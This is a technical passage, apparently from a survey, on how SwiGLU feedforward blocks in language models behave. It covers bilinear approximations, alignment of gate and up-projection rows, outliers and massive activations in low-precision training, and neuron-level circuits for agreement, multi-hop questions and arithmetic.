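Measurements on trained models partly support the approximation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations mostly have positive gate values, which suggests that the approximation suits a neuron's strongest responses. But much of a block's activity comes from gate values where SiLU is not close to $g$. In the small SwiGLU models that Ge and colleagues trained, about half of the total squared activation came from gate values below 0.88, where the sigmoid factor is less than 0.71 and the plain product $gu$ would overstate the activation by more than 40 percent.

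Pearce and colleagues tried converting a trained SwiGLU model to a bilinear one. They used the Swish family $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, which is SiLU at $\beta=1$ and $z/2$ at $\beta=0$. They started from TinyLlama-1.1B, which had been trained on 3 trillion tokens, and gradually lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then continued for another 280 million. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy trained on the same data with SiLU unchanged. The 2.3 percent gap was still shrinking, but it was about as large as the usual improvement from gating over a ReLU or GELU block.

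The experiment's title, "Your transformer is secretly bilinear", goes further than the result. The training also changed the model's weights, so the experiment shows that a SwiGLU model can become bilinear fairly easily, not that the original weights already worked that way.

Another approach is to leave the weights unchanged and find the best quadratic approximation of the block. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for this, assuming Gaussian inputs. If the inputs have mean zero, the quadratic part for a SwiGLU block is exactly half of the bilinear block. The rest of the SwiGLU block's output changes sign when $x$ does, so quadratic terms can't help fit it.

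Belrose and Rigg's quadratic approximations explained more than 95 percent of the variance in the outputs of an MNIST digit classifier with a single ReLU layer, but they left transformers for future work. The residual stream of a language model is much less like a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, as the lopsided sign counts of the "again" neuron show.

### What the gate function singles out

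The opposing view is that the gate function makes individual neurons important in a way that a quadratic form doesn't. The clearest case is a ReGLU block, which Queiruga describes as piecewise quadratic. Each neuron's gate divides the input space into an open side and a closed side, with a boundary perpendicular to the gate row. Within a region where no gate changes state, the block is exactly quadratic, with a matrix $Q_r$ that sums over only the open neurons. Crossing a boundary adds or removes one neuron's matrix. In a SwiGLU block, the same transitions are gradual.

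In a bilinear block, by contrast, different sets of neurons can compute the same function. Take two neurons with the same down-projection column. In the first, both input rows are $(1,0)$, and in the second, both are $(0,1)$, so the pair computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$. Now turn all the rows by 45 degrees. The new pair computes

$$\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2,$$

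so nothing in the function favors one pair over the other. With SiLU on the gates, the original pair gives 3.52 on the input $(2,0)$ and the rotated pair gives 3.22. The gate function has made them different.

A similar result holds for quadratic features fitted to a model's activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that the input subspaces its autoencoders recover are stable, although the individual vectors within them differ. The method applies to activations rather than feedforward weights, but the result illustrates how a quadratic form can determine a plane without determining a particular pair of vectors to describe it.

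How completely a gated block's function determines its neurons is clear from *Cryptanalytic Extraction*, which recovers weights by feeding chosen inputs to an isolated block and observing the outputs. The method relies on curvature. The matrix of second derivatives of one neuron's activation is

$$\nabla_x^2a=\mathrm{SiLU}''(g)\,u\,w_{\text{gate}}w_{\text{gate}}^\top+\mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\,\big(w_{\text{gate}}w_{\text{up}}^\top+w_{\text{up}}w_{\text{gate}}^\top\big).$$

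For large positive gate values, the first term vanishes and the second approaches $2M$, the curvature of a bilinear neuron. At smaller gate values, the first term reveals the gate row by itself, so the attack searches for it at those values. No term contains the up-projection row alone, because the activation is linear in the up value when the gate value is fixed, so the two rows are not interchangeable in a SwiGLU block.

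In a test on a Llama block restricted to 256 input coordinates, the attack recovered all 8,192 gate directions. In high-precision calculations on six layers of a Qwen model, the recovered weights reproduced the block's outputs with median errors below 0.001 percent. The attack could recover an up-projection row only in combination with its down-projection column, up to the usual arbitrary scale. These results show that neurons are real units of the block's mathematics, but not that a neuron represents a single concept, since a block with random weights would presumably have recoverable neurons too.

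*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) provides more direct evidence about concepts by testing whether the signs of SwiGLU neurons' activations on single-token inputs distinguish 175 concepts. It finds readable structure in individual neurons and concludes that this structure survives the gate. The measurements are correlational, and the paper doesn't claim that the neurons cause the model to represent these concepts. The measurements also can't show that the gate function is responsible for the structure. SiLU never changes the sign of the gate value, so a bilinear neuron with the same rows would have the same signs on the same inputs.

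The gate function does give the up-projection row one effect that it wouldn't have in a bilinear block. Suppose that a neuron's gate and up values vary independently and both average zero. The best linear approximation of its activation is then

$$a\approx\overline{\mathrm{SiLU}(g)}\;u,$$

where the bar denotes an average over inputs. The gate row contributes nothing of its own to this approximation, but the up-projection row does. If the gate values follow a standard normal distribution, the average is about 0.21, so the neuron passes on about a fifth of the up value regardless of what the gate row detects. For a bilinear neuron, the corresponding factor is the average of $g$ itself, which is zero here.

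When gates are mostly closed, as in trained models, the average gate output can be negative. It is roughly −0.1 when gate values are normally distributed around −1 instead of 0. This is consistent with the damping that *Closed Gates Leak* measured. The effect depends on the up-projection row and the average gate output, not on any particular pairing of input features.

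## Aligned gate and up-projection weights, outliers and massive activations

In a few neurons, the gate and up-projection rows point in nearly the same direction or nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron approximately squares the input's projection onto that direction, so its activation can become extremely large. These outliers can destabilize training in low-precision number formats. Aligned neurons also help create massive activations, which are values in the residual stream hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. They aren't the only cause, because massive activations also appear in models whose gate and up-projection rows can't align.

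### Squaring a single reading

If a neuron's two input rows are identical, its gate and up values are the same number $z$, and its activation is

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,z=z^2\,\sigma(z).$$

Readings of 2, 4 and 8 give activations of 3.5, 15.7 and 64. Once the gate is well open, doubling the reading roughly quadruples the activation. For the same readings, an ungated GELU neuron gives only 1.95, 4 and 8. If the rows are opposite instead of identical, the activation has the same size but is negative, and the flip symmetry makes the two cases equivalent.

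Quadratic growth doesn't require alignment, since the two-coordinate neuron with orthogonal rows also outputs 15.7 on the input $(4,4)$. But the input to that neuron must be large in two directions at once, instead of just one as with an aligned neuron.

Normalization limits how large a neuron's activation can get. Before the learned scale, RMSNorm gives every input a length of $\sqrt d$, which is 64 at a width of 4,096. A neuron whose gate and up-projection rows have length 1 can then reach an activation of about 4,096 if the rows are identical and half that if they are orthogonal, while an ungated neuron can reach 64. Normalization doesn't stop the input's length from being concentrated in one direction.

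### Alignment during long training

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in FP8, an 8-bit number format. The loss looked normal at first, then diverged after about 220 billion tokens, roughly twice as far as earlier FP8 experiments had gone. Their explanation has three premises:

1. Over long training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) drives the gate and up-projection rows of some neurons together.
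2. Alignment makes these neurons quadratic, so they occasionally produce very large activations.
3. These outliers exceed what the number format can hold.

The third premise depends on how FP8 training scales activations. The standard 8-bit format for activations can't represent numbers above 448, so software multiplies each matrix of activations by a scaling factor before converting it. A common method, delayed scaling, saves time by choosing the factor from activation sizes in previous training steps. When an outlier suddenly appears, that factor is too large and the scaled value overflows.

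Fishman and colleagues found that maximum activations were stable early in training, but that large ones appeared sporadically after 200 billion tokens. FP8 training converged when they kept only the SwiGLU output in a 16-bit format, which suggests that the failure to converge starts in the hidden activations. According to Graphcore Research's summary of the work, *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, the gate and up-projection weights start out uncorrelated and become correlated late in training, when the outliers appear.

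For the first premise, Fishman and colleagues offer a theorem. They add the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(\|w_{\text{gate}}\|^2+\|w_{\text{up}}\|^2)$ to the loss and consider a point where the gradients are zero. Let $\delta_n$ be the derivative of the loss on example $n$ with respect to the neuron's activation. Then

$$w_{\text{up}}=A\,w_{\text{gate}},\qquad w_{\text{gate}}\approx A\,w_{\text{up}},\qquad A=-\frac1\mu\sum_n\delta_n\,\sigma(g_n)\,x_nx_n^\top.$$

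The second equation leaves out a term containing the slope of the sigmoid, which is negligible only if the gate is wide open or firmly closed on every example. Adding and subtracting the equations gives

$$A(w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})=w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}},\qquad A(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}})=-(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}).$$

Unless both 1 and −1 are eigenvalues of $A$, the sum or the difference of the rows must be zero. The rows are therefore opposite or identical, which is the theorem's conclusion.

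However, $A$ can have both eigenvalues. If the best thing a neuron can do is multiply two unrelated features of the input, training can settle with one row on each feature and the rows orthogonal, even if the gate is always either fully open or fully closed. So weight decay doesn't always align the rows. The argument for alignment applies to neurons that need only a single input direction.

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured alignment directly in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, while training models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. They compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that uses gated linear attention, a cheaper alternative to standard attention. The average absolute cosine between gate and up-projection rows rose steadily during training and was higher in the Qwen model. This supports the claim that the rows become more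 aligned during training, but it doesn't show that weight decay is the cause. A layer average could also be the same whether a few neurons are strongly aligned or many are slightly aligned.

Outliers cause even larger rounding errors in 4 bits. The largest magnitude the format can represent is 6 and the smallest above zero is 0.5, and each small block of values shares a scaling factor. If the largest magnitude in a block is 600, the factor has to be about 100, and every value in the block with magnitude below 25 rounds to zero. Dong and colleagues found that large activations move between coordinates early in training and later settle in a few fixed ones, which they call hot channels.

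### Feedforward blocks as quadratic amplifiers

The outliers above are hidden activations inside the feedforward block, whereas massive activations occur in the residual stream, in a few coordinates of a few tokens, most often the first token of the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama 2 7B. The feedforward block of the second layer creates them, later layers leave them almost unchanged, and the feedforward block of layer 31 of 32 cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign.

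Sun and colleagues describe the blocks that create and cancel these values as directional quadratic amplifiers. The derivation starts from the bilinear approximation:

1. On the affected tokens, SiLU leaves the gate values almost unchanged, so the hidden activations are close to the plain products $gu$.
2. What the block writes to coordinate $k$ of the stream is then a quadratic form $x^\top Q_k x$, where $Q_k$ is the interaction matrix for that coordinate.
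3. For the affected coordinates, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $Q_k$ is far larger than the others. If $v$ is its eigenvector and $\theta$ the angle between $v$ and the input, the block writes approximately

$$\lambda\,(v\cdot x)^2=\lambda\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

An input whose cosine with $v$ is 0.1 therefore produces only 1 percent of the output that a perfectly aligned input would. This explains why so few tokens have massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the affected coordinates also share nearly the same $v$, so they spike together, in proportions set by their eigenvalues.

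The weights of Llama 2 7B fit this account well. Only the blocks that create and cancel massive activations have unusually large interaction matrices, and only for the affected coordinates. Within those blocks, the largest down-projection weights for these coordinates belong to neurons whose gate and up-projection rows are nearly collinear. Across 1,024 sentences, SiLU had little effect on the direction or overall size of the affected tokens' gate vectors.

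The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. This map turns the token's vector toward $v$, which triggers the amplifier. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 percent of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first.

To test what massive activations depend on, they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time.

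| Model | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU baseline | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Ungated GELU block | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer as feedforward block | 688 | 12.5 |
| More attention instead of feedforward blocks | 637 | 10.8 |
| SwiGLU without weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |

A GELU neuron can't square its input, yet the GELU model has massive activations almost as large as the baseline's. So although the quadratic amplifier describes how trained SwiGLU models produce massive activations, a model can produce them without it.

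The last row also complicates the role of weight decay, because removing it should have made the outliers smaller if its main effect were to create them by aligning weight rows. Weight decay may well turn some rows toward each other while also keeping all weights smaller. The experiment also measured the residual stream, not the hidden activations that Fishman and colleagues were concerned with.

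Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B emerge in a single layer, layer 7. They attribute these activations to the combined effect of the feedforward weights and the RMSNorm before them. At that layer, the RMSNorm's learned scale is large on the coordinates where the first token's values are concentrated, so the token's vector is unusually large when it enters the feedforward block, which amplifies it further.

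This agrees with the amplifier account more than it might seem, because the learned scale can be folded into the input matrices, as Sun and colleagues do. A large scale on one coordinate enlarges the matching entry in every neuron's gate and up-projection rows, which can bring the two rows closer to parallel or antiparallel. Cosines between the stored rows don't include this effect.

### One coordinate and a few neurons

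In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) challenged the first step of the derivation. They compared the gate values with their SiLU outputs on the first token, in the block that creates massive activations. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They concluded that the approximation is adequate in only one of the six models they tested.

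The comparison covers every neuron in the block, however, and an amplifier needs the approximation to hold only for the neurons that dominate the output. Mao and colleagues' own analysis suggests that there are very few of these. If one input coordinate has a large positive value $t$ and neuron $j$ has a positive gate weight $w_{\text{gate},j}$ on it, the neuron's activation approaches

$$a_j\approx t^2\,w_{\text{gate},j}\,w_{\text{up},j},$$

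where both weights are the single entries for that coordinate. In Llama 3.2 1B, the coordinate that matters is number 894. Multiplying each neuron's two entries by the length of its down-projection column gives its share of the output, and neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of squares. In the other five models, two or three neurons dominate. The challenge therefore narrows the amplifier from a whole block to a few neurons, but those neurons still square a reading.

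Coordinate 894 of the normalized input averages about 8.8 on first tokens in Llama 3.2 1B. In the example Mao and colleagues show, all other coordinates are below 2 in magnitude. They also fed the block random inputs with a few very large values. The output had massive activations when the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in either of two other coordinates.

A large value in this one coordinate can trigger massive activations, but the rest of the first token's vector apparently helps too. Mao and colleagues say the coordinate controls the effect, but another of their experiments supports only this weaker claim. Massive activations normally accompany an attention sink, a token that receives a very large share of attention. In ten ordinary sentences, the first token received 89 percent of the attention in the next layer. That share stayed about the same when they lowered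 the coordinate from 8.8 to values as low as −2.5. It fell to about 46 percent only at −7.5 and below, and massive activations were gone at −25.

### Read-blindness

An amplifier explains how large values enter the residual stream, but not why later layers leave them there. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, propose that later blocks barely read the affected coordinates, so they can't correct them, while continuing to write to them. They call this read-blindness and score it for each coordinate $k$ by

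$$\frac{1}{1+r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the total squared weight on the coordinate in the gate and up-projection matrices, divided by the average over all coordinates. An average coordinate scores 0.5 and one that the block ignores completely scores 1.

They trained three Llama-style models and one Qwen3-style model, with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. In each, nearly every massive coordinate scored higher than nearly every other coordinate, but the difference was moderate. Massive coordinates typically scored 0.59 to 0.66 in their highest-scoring layer, which means they still had about 50 to 70 percent of the average squared weight. The value matrices of the attention blocks, which determine what information attention moves, had even less weight on these coordinates, with scores of 0.70 to 0.78.

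Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then followed the 1.28-billion-parameter model through 20,000 training steps to see which property appeared first. By step 2,300, read-blindness in the feedforward blocks clearly distinguished the coordinates that would become massive. The strength of the quadratic amplifier did so by step 4,500. The researchers acknowledge that this order, observed in one training run, doesn't show that blindness causes the amplifier to form, since both could follow from something earlier.

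The order may also partly reflect which is easier to detect. The blindness score adds up 16,384 weights per coordinate in this model, so even a small systematic difference stands out from the noise, whereas an amplifier can depend on only a few neurons.

In a second experiment, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues fixed the gate and up-projection matrices at random orthogonal values throughout training. This prevents feedforward blocks from becoming read-blind and gate and up-projection rows from learning to align. The model still developed 11 massive coordinates, though the largest value was 681 instead of about 2,270, so neither read-blindness nor learned alignment is necessary for massive activations. One would expect smaller values without a trained amplifier, but fixing two large matrices also removes much of the model's capacity to learn, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

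The two accounts are mostly compatible, since one concerns how the values arise and the other why they last, but they differ on whether massive coordinates share an input direction. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the strongest eigenvectors for different massive coordinates had a typical absolute cosine of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for other coordinates. Sun and colleagues found nearly identical eigenvectors in Llama 2 7B. The smaller model was trained on only 5 billion tokens, so the common direction may need more training or a larger model to form.

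### Blocks that limit outliers

The mildest remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, leaves the function unchanged. Introduced by Fishman and colleagues, it multiplies each neuron's activation by its own scaling factor before the conversion to FP8 and compensates for the factor afterwards. The rows can still align, but one neuron's outlier no longer determines how the others are rounded. With this change, Fishman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in FP8 that matched a 16-bit version on downstream tasks and trained up to 34 percent faster.

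Dong and colleagues take a similar approach to 4-bit training by estimating the rounding error in hot channels and adding it back. This correction, together with higher precision for some sensitive operations, reduced the loss gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94 to 0.58 percent in their 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Other designs change the function. OpenAI's gpt-oss models clamp the up value and cap the gate value, a design that Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, call SwiGLU-Clip. They object that a hard limit may discard useful information above the threshold. Their own block, PowLU, keeps SiLU for negative gate values and replaces it for positive ones:

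$$a=g^{\,3/(\sqrt g+1)}\,\sigma(g)\;u.$$

The exponent shrinks as the gate value grows. At $g=4$ it equals 1, so PowLU and SwiGLU give the same output. The gate's output peaks at about 5.3 near $g=13$ and then slowly declines, so for large values the activation no longer grows with the square of the input. The table compares neurons with identical rows and includes the capped block of Kimi K3 from the first section.

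| Reading $z$ | SwiGLU | PowLU | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 41 | 30 |
| 16 | 256 | 84 | 56 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 153 | 86 |

Jiang and colleagues tested PowLU in mixtures of experts. At 7.9 billion total parameters and 600 billion training tokens, the average over their 17 benchmarks is 41.6 for PowLU and 40.4 for both SwiGLU and SwiGLU-Clip. At 124 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens, it is 61.9 for PowLU and 61.0 for SwiGLU. ARC-Challenge alone accounts for about 40 percent of that 0.9-point difference. In much smaller models, the loss curves of PowLU and SwiGLU are almost identical. The small gains could be chance, so the safest reading is that PowLU does not reduce quality.

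PowLU is meant to make training more stable, and the evidence that it does is encouraging but limited. In a large FP8 training run with SwiGLU, the loss began to spike after about 76,200 steps. When Jiang and colleagues switched the model to SwiGLU-Clip partway through training, the loss still spiked around step 77,000. When they switched it to PowLU, the loss stayed smooth. SwiGLU was also stable in a 16-bit run, so the problem came from combining SwiGLU with FP8.

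For massive activations, changing the normalization works better than changing the feedforward block. Adding an RMSNorm to each block's output lowered the largest value in Sun and colleagues' models from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. This agrees with earlier evidence, cited in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), that links outliers to gated units in general and to normalizing only a block's input. A gate function that limits outliers therefore addresses just one of their sources.

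### Why most rows remain nearly orthogonal

In most neurons, the gate and up-projection rows are nearly orthogonal, but a few neurons can still have strongly aligned rows. Llama 3.2 1B has 8,192 neurons per layer, and one of them is mainly responsible for creating its massive activations. Even if that neuron's two rows were perfectly aligned, they would raise the layer's average cosine by only about 0.0001.

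The conditions of Fishman and colleagues' theorem also don't hold for a typical neuron. The theorem requires gate values to be far from zero, where the sigmoid is flat, on all examples. In the Mixtral layers discussed earlier, SiLU's outputs cluster near their minimum. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.17, about two thirds of its maximum of 0.25, so the term that the theorem neglects isn't small.

A neuron can also amplify one coordinate strongly without having nearly parallel rows. Suppose both rows have length 1 and an entry of 0.5 on the same coordinate, but are otherwise orthogonal. Their cosine is only 0.25. If that coordinate is 40 and the others are near zero, both readings are 20 and the activation is 400. Mao and colleagues' formula depends on this shared entry, not on the angle between the rows, so a survey of cosines could miss some of the neurons that produce the largest outliers.

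## Hidden activations as the nodes of circuits

Massive activations show that a few neurons can dominate what a block writes. Small groups of neurons also seem to account for much of a model's performance on ordinary language tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 hidden activations are enough to make a verb agree with its subject when the model's other hidden activations carry no information about the sentence. Such results come from circuit tracing, which looks for the parts of a model that produce a particular answer. They are good evidence that a neuron is a useful unit of analysis, at least on short tasks with one-word answers. They reveal less about up-projection rows, because a hidden activation combines the gate and up values into one number.

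### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for a particular behavior. Its nodes are numbers that the model computes at a given token position, and its edges record how strongly one node influences another. The same neuron at two positions counts as two nodes.

To test a circuit, researchers run the model with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average over a data set. Those nodes then carry no information about the sentence at hand. Let $m$ be a score for the behavior, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over test sentences. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two measures:

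$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ keeps only the circuit's nodes active, $\overline C$ keeps only the other nodes active, and $\varnothing$ fixes every node at its average. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the model with every node fixed scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.6 and the rest of the model scores 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

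Faithfulness alone can be misleading because a model may have redundant groups of neurons. If two separate groups can each produce the right verb, each has a faithfulness near 1. But each also has a completeness near 1, because the other group can still produce the right verb without it.

### Three candidates for nodes

In a circuit, the nodes for a feedforward block can be hidden activations, block outputs or SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden activations per layer at each token. The down-projection turns them into a block output with 4,096 coordinates. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used have 32,768 features, eight times the model's width. An SAE reconstructs the output imperfectly, so its error can be included in the circuit as an extra node.

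(Terminology varies here too. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use "neuron activation" for the gate's output, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$, without the up value.)

Hidden activations and block outputs differ by only one matrix multiplication, but the hidden dimensions form a privileged basis, meaning the architecture singles out those axes. SiLU and the elementwise multiplication act on each hidden dimension separately, so rotating the gate and up values to mix several neurons would generally change what the block computes.

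The architecture does not single out the output coordinates as it does the hidden activations. Later blocks read the residual stream through dot products, and RMSNorm divides by a length, which rotation preserves. After folding the learned RMSNorm scales into the matrices, one could therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's outputs. This would change what each output coordinate represents but leave the value of every hidden activation the same. A few coordinates do stand out in trained models, as massive activations show, but nothing in this architecture requires it.

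An active neuron adds a multiple of its entire down-projection column to the block's output, which usually changes thousands of coordinates at once. The effect of one important hidden activation can therefore be spread across thousands of output coordinates that each matter only slightly.

### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared the candidates on four subject-verb agreement tasks. In the simplest, a prompt such as "The parents" should be followed by "are" rather than "is". In the other three, the verb is inside a relative clause, separated from its subject by a relative clause, or separated from its subject by a phrase such as "near the cars". Each prompt has a counterfactual version that switches the subject between singular and plural, such as "The parent". For each task, they scored every node on 300 training pairs, kept the highest-scoring nodes, and tested the resulting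 circuit on 40 other pairs.

They first scored nodes with integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over ten steps between each node's counterfactual and original values. Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of block outputs. A few hidden activations had very high scores. The important hidden activations were spread throughout the model's depth, while the important block outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

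SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than hidden activations, but this gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to another scoring method, RelP. About 200 neurons then reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, out of 458,752 at every token position. Hidden activations also did far better than block outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so the result isn't limited to SwiGLU models.

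Earlier work had suggested that neurons were poor units for circuits. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pythia-70M, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of neurons to earlier studies' use of block outputs as the neurons and integrated gradients to score them. They also speculate that gated blocks may let a model store more features while keeping its activations sparse. Pythia is ungated and much smaller than Llama, so the choice of model may also explain some of the difference in results. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of gating by comparing otherwise similar models.

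The count of 200 neurons also excludes attention, which runs normally when all the nodes are hidden activations. These neurons are the part of the feedforward blocks needed for the task, so they don't fully explain how the model finds the subject and chooses the verb.

### How RelP scores a neuron

Activation patching measures a neuron's importance directly by replacing its activation with the counterfactual value, running the model again, and seeing how the score changes. This takes a separate run for each neuron at each position. Multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the score takes much less compute, but this estimate is accurate only for small changes. For feedforward outputs in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.006 between this estimate and actual patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP.

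RelP leaves the model's forward computation alone and changes only how gradients flow backward:

1. It freezes the sigmoid inside SiLU. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)=\sigma(g)\,g$, treating $\sigma(g)$ as a constant makes the function a straight line through the origin. At a gate value of −1.28, where SiLU has its minimum, the true slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would give the gate no credit. The frozen slope is 0.22.
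2. It freezes the number that each RMSNorm divides by, and does the same with the attention weights. Both operations then become linear.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the gate and up branches multiply.
4. It multiplies each node's gradient by the node's change in activation. One backward pass is enough to score every node, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments.

The third step prevents double counting. With the sigmoid frozen at $s$, a neuron's activation is $a=s\,g\,u$. Multiplying each reading by its own derivative gives

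$$g\,(s\,u)=a\qquad\text{and}\qquad u\,(s\,g)=a,$$

so the gate and the up-projection would each receive credit for the whole activation. For the two-coordinate neuron on the input $(2,3)$, this makes 10.57 units of credit for an activation of 5.28. Halving gives each branch 2.64. Without it, the excess would double at every gated block along a path, reaching a factor of 1,024 after ten blocks. Arora and colleagues prove that halving conserves the total score from layer to layer. They call this property "completeness" as well, but it has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit.

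Halving treats the gate and the up-projection as equally responsible for the activation. Conservation alone doesn't require this, since a 70/30 split would also add up to $a$. The equal split also ignores which of the two values differs between the prompts. Suppose the gate value is 2 in both prompts, while the up value is 1 in the counterfactual prompt and 3 in the original. The activation then differs by 3.52, entirely because of the up value, but RelP attributes only 1.76 to the change in the up value. It attributes nothing to the gate value, which didn't change, so half of the effect is left unattributed. An ordinary gradient would attribute the full 3.52 to the up value in this case.

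RelP scores therefore can't show whether a neuron's gate or its up-projection matters more. The equal split can also undervalue early neurons that affect later ones through a single branch. This doesn't undermine the results on agreement, because Arora and colleagues tested their circuits in the unmodified model. A poor scoring rule could have made those circuits larger than necessary, but they still had to pass that test.

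RelP's advantage also depends on the size of the nodes. On a benchmark whose nodes are whole attention heads and feedforward blocks, RelP only tied with a plain gradient method on average across five tasks in Llama 3.1.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 50 questions of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored neurons by their contribution to the summed logits of the five likeliest next tokens and kept those responsible for at least 0.5 percent of the total. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every task.

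The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six clusters. They then steered the clusters by multiplying the activations in each by a separately chosen constant between −4 and 4.

| Cluster | Neurons | Example and its description | Steering changed the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
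| Capital | 6 | 19.2520, Washington, D.C. | yes |
| State | 6 | 19.4478, statehood | no |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.12136, mainly Houston | yes |
| Texas | 2 | 21.3093 | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 23.8079, "is" in text about state capitals | yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30.8371, words ending in "un" | yes |

The changes in the model's answers fit the clusters' labels. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas cluster, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of another state.

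Neuron 23.8079 had the highest score in the "say a capital" cluster, so it was tested on all 50 questions by scaling its activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model has already computed the state by that point, and that the neuron helps with the second step, going from the state to its capital.

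The neuron and 12 others among the 23 have negative activations on these questions, which fits the earlier finding that the up value is positive about as often as negative when activations are strong. A tool that showed only positive activations would miss the role of more than half of these neurons.

The six clusters match categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in another model in 2025 using transcoder features. This match is weaker evidence than the steering, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew those categories. Some labels also fit their neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas.

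### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found an even smaller group of neurons with a different method. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model apparently adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. When they copied the model's internal representation of an ordinary sum into a question about months, weekdays or hours, the model gave the matching answer at least 40 percent of the time.

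To find the neurons that compute the sum, Feucht and colleagues first trained a low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream to capture the answer. Swapping its contents between two prompts changed the model's answer accordingly. They then scored each neuron in layer 18 by the share of its down-projection column's length that lies in this subspace. This share doesn't depend on the column's arbitrary scale. For addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. A random column would score about 0.06, but they chose the 0.4 threshold by eye.

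They tested the 28 neurons by setting activations in layer 18 to zero or reversing their signs. The table gives accuracy in percent. The calendar and clock tasks add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 |
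| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 |

"Only the 28 active" applies only to layer 18; all other layers worked normally. Reversing the signs of the activations did more damage than removing the activations. Reversing them has the same effect as reversing the signs of the 28 up-projection rows but not the down-projection columns, so the sign that the up value gives to an activation is essential here.

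Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane in the residual stream, and together they produce a vector whose angle encodes the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set only those two to zero, the model gave more probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity.

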